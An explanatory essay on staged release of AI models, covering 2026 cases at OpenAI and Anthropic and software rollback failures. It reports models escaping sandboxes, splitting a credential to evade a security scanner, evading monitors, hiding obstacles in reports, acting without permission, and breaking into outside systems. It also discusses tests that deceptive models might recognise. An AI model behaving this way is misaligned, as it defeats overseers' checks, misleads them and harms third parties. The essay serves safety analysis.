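In 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to release a language model in stages. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It published larger ones in May and August and the largest in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay gave universities time to study whether GPT-2's writing fooled readers and whether software could detect it. But because OpenAI was publishing the weights, it could delay the next version but couldn't recall the ones it had already released. Two researchers also released their own copy of the largest version in August, three months before OpenAI did. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so its release doesn't show whether staged release would have contained a dangerous model.

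Anthropic used a partner stage for a different purpose in April 2026, when it gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos model. It offered the public a related model, Fable 5, two months later. The flaws that partners repaired in that time stayed repaired, whatever happened to the model afterwards.

Anthropic learned much less about Fable's safeguards from the partner stage. Its partners had a version with weaker safeguards, and presumably little reason to look for ways around them. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of the public release. An early stage gives good evidence about later ones only if the product and its users are similar in both.

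### OpenAI's long-running model

The best-documented case of an early stage catching a problem comes from inside OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it also tended to work around its restrictions, a problem that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

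In one case, staff asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest, and to post the results only on the company's internal messaging service. The contest's instructions told entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it, and it spent an hour finding a flaw that let it out. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

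In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to access other systems' private answers. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later, so the scanner never checked the whole credential. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked actions one at a time.

OpenAI paused the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then retested the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access.

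This is good evidence that limited use can reveal things that testing doesn't. The evidence that the fix worked is weaker. OpenAI rated everything the monitor missed as low severity, but one miss was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

The contest entry also shows that even a small leak is hard to undo. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method. Several later record-breaking entries used it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

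### GPT-6 Astra's limited release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. Roughly, the rating means a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

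OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations in its Daybreak programme got the model first, with paying customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI also planned to stage access to the most advanced hacking functions, giving them to a small group of testers and then to more organisations that defend computer systems. Everyone else would get a version that refuses requests to use those functions.

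The restriction by ability probably did more for safety than the few days' delay, which gave defenders little time to repair anything. Its value depends on how reliably the model refuses forbidden requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Refusals alone therefore wouldn't keep a persistent attacker out, though the true figure should be lower because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has further filters and can close an attacker's account.

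Even this short wait frustrated customers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, and Sam Altman apologised for the staggered release.

OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its tests. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol and drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. But Astra was also better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to try. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

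### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In late September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission.

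By stopping at this stage, OpenAI lost some sales and suffered some embarrassment, but it didn't have to take a product away from any customer. Withdrawing the model a year later would have been much harder. The decision also shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back a finished model even while competing with rivals.

The decision to halt the rollout was still OpenAI's own, and outsiders couldn't check the standard it used. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying problem.

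A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says it is meant for complex professional work. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitors in some tests.

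Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the problems OpenAI cited for shelving GPT-6.1. The replacement may still be a clear improvement on the shelved model, since the report compares it with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. But Barez's concern about independent checks applies here too. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI accepted a lower standard.

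### The Hugging Face breach

A staged release can't protect the public from harm a model does before the first stage. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Nobody had released the models to do this or asked them to attack the company.

OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused the training of new models for two weeks, isolated its test environments more strictly and added monitoring. The breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has deactivated.

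OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than in public use. This is partly unavoidable, because testers have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do. The first stage therefore needs the strongest containment, even though it has the fewest users.

Despite those changes, in September another OpenAI model under test exploited a flaw in its network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot, and OpenAI suspended the training of its most powerful models. Bloomberg reported in November that training had only recently resumed, after the company cut off the models' internet access.

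OpenAI also admitted in September that its models had accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and testing. The Korea Times reports that this happened in June, but Australia heard about it only in September, through an email to a public mailbox. The websites' owners had never agreed to take part in a test.

### What a clean pilot can rule out

A developer might give a model to 100,000 people and see no case of some serious harm. By the rule of three, used earlier for drug trials, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be about 36,000 cases. The developer would need more than 3.6 million pilot users with no cases to bring that upper limit below 1,000.

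Even 36,000 may be too low, because the developer may not notice every case. If it notices only one in ten, a clean pilot is consistent with 360,000 cases. The 36,000 figure also covers only a period as long as the pilot. If the pilot lasted a week and the risk stayed the same, there could be 36,000 cases a week, or almost 1.9 million a year.

The calculation works best for accidental harms that affect users more or less at random, such as a model giving a bad answer about medicines. It doesn't work for deliberate misuse, because criminals aren't a random sample. Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to use the model for a terrible crime. A user base of 1.2 billion would include 1,200 such people, but a random group of 100,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. If the developer vets its pilot users, the chance is lower still.

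Attackers can also wait for the general release, and once one of them finds a jailbreak, thousands of others can copy it. The rate of misuse may therefore rise suddenly after a long quiet period. To compensate, developers pay testers to behave like attackers, and they learn much more from this than from watching ordinary users. But testers can try only the attacks they think of, and the number of cases is a poor guide to how bad the worst one would be.

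A pilot of a few weeks can't show slow social harms, such as what years of use might do to people's skills or friendships. Some effects also depend on how many people use the model. If a few pupils in a school write their essays with AI, teachers can carry on much as before, but if nearly all of them do, the school may have to change how it teaches and examines. A pilot on 1% of pupils in every school would miss this, however long it lasted. A developer would do better to give the model to a few whole schools and compare them with similar schools that don't have it.

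A small trial may also miss problems with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave in groups, and that a group's size can change the outcome.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams doubt whether their framework suits slow social harms. Such harms may never produce an obvious incident, so there may be no clear point at which to pull the system back.

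### When a rollback fails

Software companies have been releasing and withdrawing updates for decades, and two of their worst failures show how a rollback can disappoint.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made them crash. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already failed. Many couldn't start up properly, so they couldn't receive the corrected version, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

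CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages. But it sent updates like this one, which describe the latest threats, to everyone at once, because customers want immediate protection from new attacks. Even a short first stage would probably have prevented most of the damage, since the fault appeared within minutes on affected machines. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates in stages too.

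The provider of a hosted AI model could return to an old version without having to repair other people's computers. But doing so wouldn't restore customer files that an AI agent had deleted or correct false invoices it had sent.

At Knight Capital, an American trading firm, the rollback itself did harm. In the summer of 2012, Knight installed new trading software on its servers over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading program, which was still on the eighth server. When the stock market opened on 1 August, that server began sending a flood of unwanted orders.

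Knight's engineers didn't know the cause but suspected the new software, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The orders then set off the old program on those servers as well, and the losses grew faster. Knight lost about $440 million in under an hour and never recovered as an independent company.

Knight had installed its software in stages but learned nothing from this because the new function stayed switched off until 1 August. The earlier version was also no longer safe, because the incoming orders had changed. An AI company's older model could likewise become unsafe after it is replaced, if attackers learn how to jailbreak it or customers give it access to tools that it handles badly. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest that a company may need to withdraw previous versions as well. Rehearsing a rollback would reveal some of these problems before a crisis.

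### Competition and the first serious failure

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models in stages is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. On this view, a company that kept a model in the laboratory until it seemed perfectly safe would learn too little and then release it to everyone at once. A gradual release reveals problems while they are small and gives people time to adapt.

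The record supports much of the case for staged deployment. Limited use of OpenAI's long-running model revealed escapes that the company's earlier tests had missed, although it would have been better to know in advance which failures to look for. Mythos Preview gave software companies two months to repair flaws.

Competition weakens the argument for staged deployment because the benefits depend on how long each stage lasts, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI as releasing models at "breakneck speed". The company launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two smaller models later that month, with GPT-6.1 due in October. GPT-6.2 then arrived days before Anthropic's stock market debut, though the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI rushed. At this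 pace, harms that take months to appear won't show up in one model before the next replaces it.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams add that competition may lead companies to play down risks so that they can release models sooner. That would make incidents more likely and make safety depend too heavily on the ability to pull a model back.

Governments could reduce the pressure by requiring every developer to spend a minimum time at each stage. The White House's informal request to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners had a similar effect, and OpenAI kept testing the model with them in the meantime. A rule for only one company would mostly help its rivals, and even a national rule wouldn't bind developers abroad.

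A more basic objection is that some failures may leave no chance to learn from them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people will have to get the first dangerously capable system right on the first try, because a serious mistake with it could kill everyone. If he is right, the early stages would provide plenty of evidence, but only about systems too weak to do such damage.

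Supporters of staged release can answer that smaller failures usually come before large ones. The models that escaped their sandboxes in 2026 did limited damage, and the escapes led OpenAI to pause training and strengthen its monitoring. If dangerous behaviour grows gradually from one model to the next, there will be more such warnings.

That answer works only if a dangerous model would misbehave early. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it could avoid detection. There is no good evidence that any current model has such a plan. But GPT-6.2 Astra is more aware of being tested, which makes a good result harder to interpret, since the model might behave well partly because it recognises the test. Observing real use helps, unless the model also behaves well there until it has enough access to do serious damage.

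Staged deployment works best for harms that are common, quick to appear, easy to recognise and small enough to survive. If nobody could recover from a harm, the developer has to find the danger before the first stage or contain the model well enough to prevent it. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass an evaluation before employees can use them, but running the evaluation is itself risky, since the Hugging Face breach began during one.
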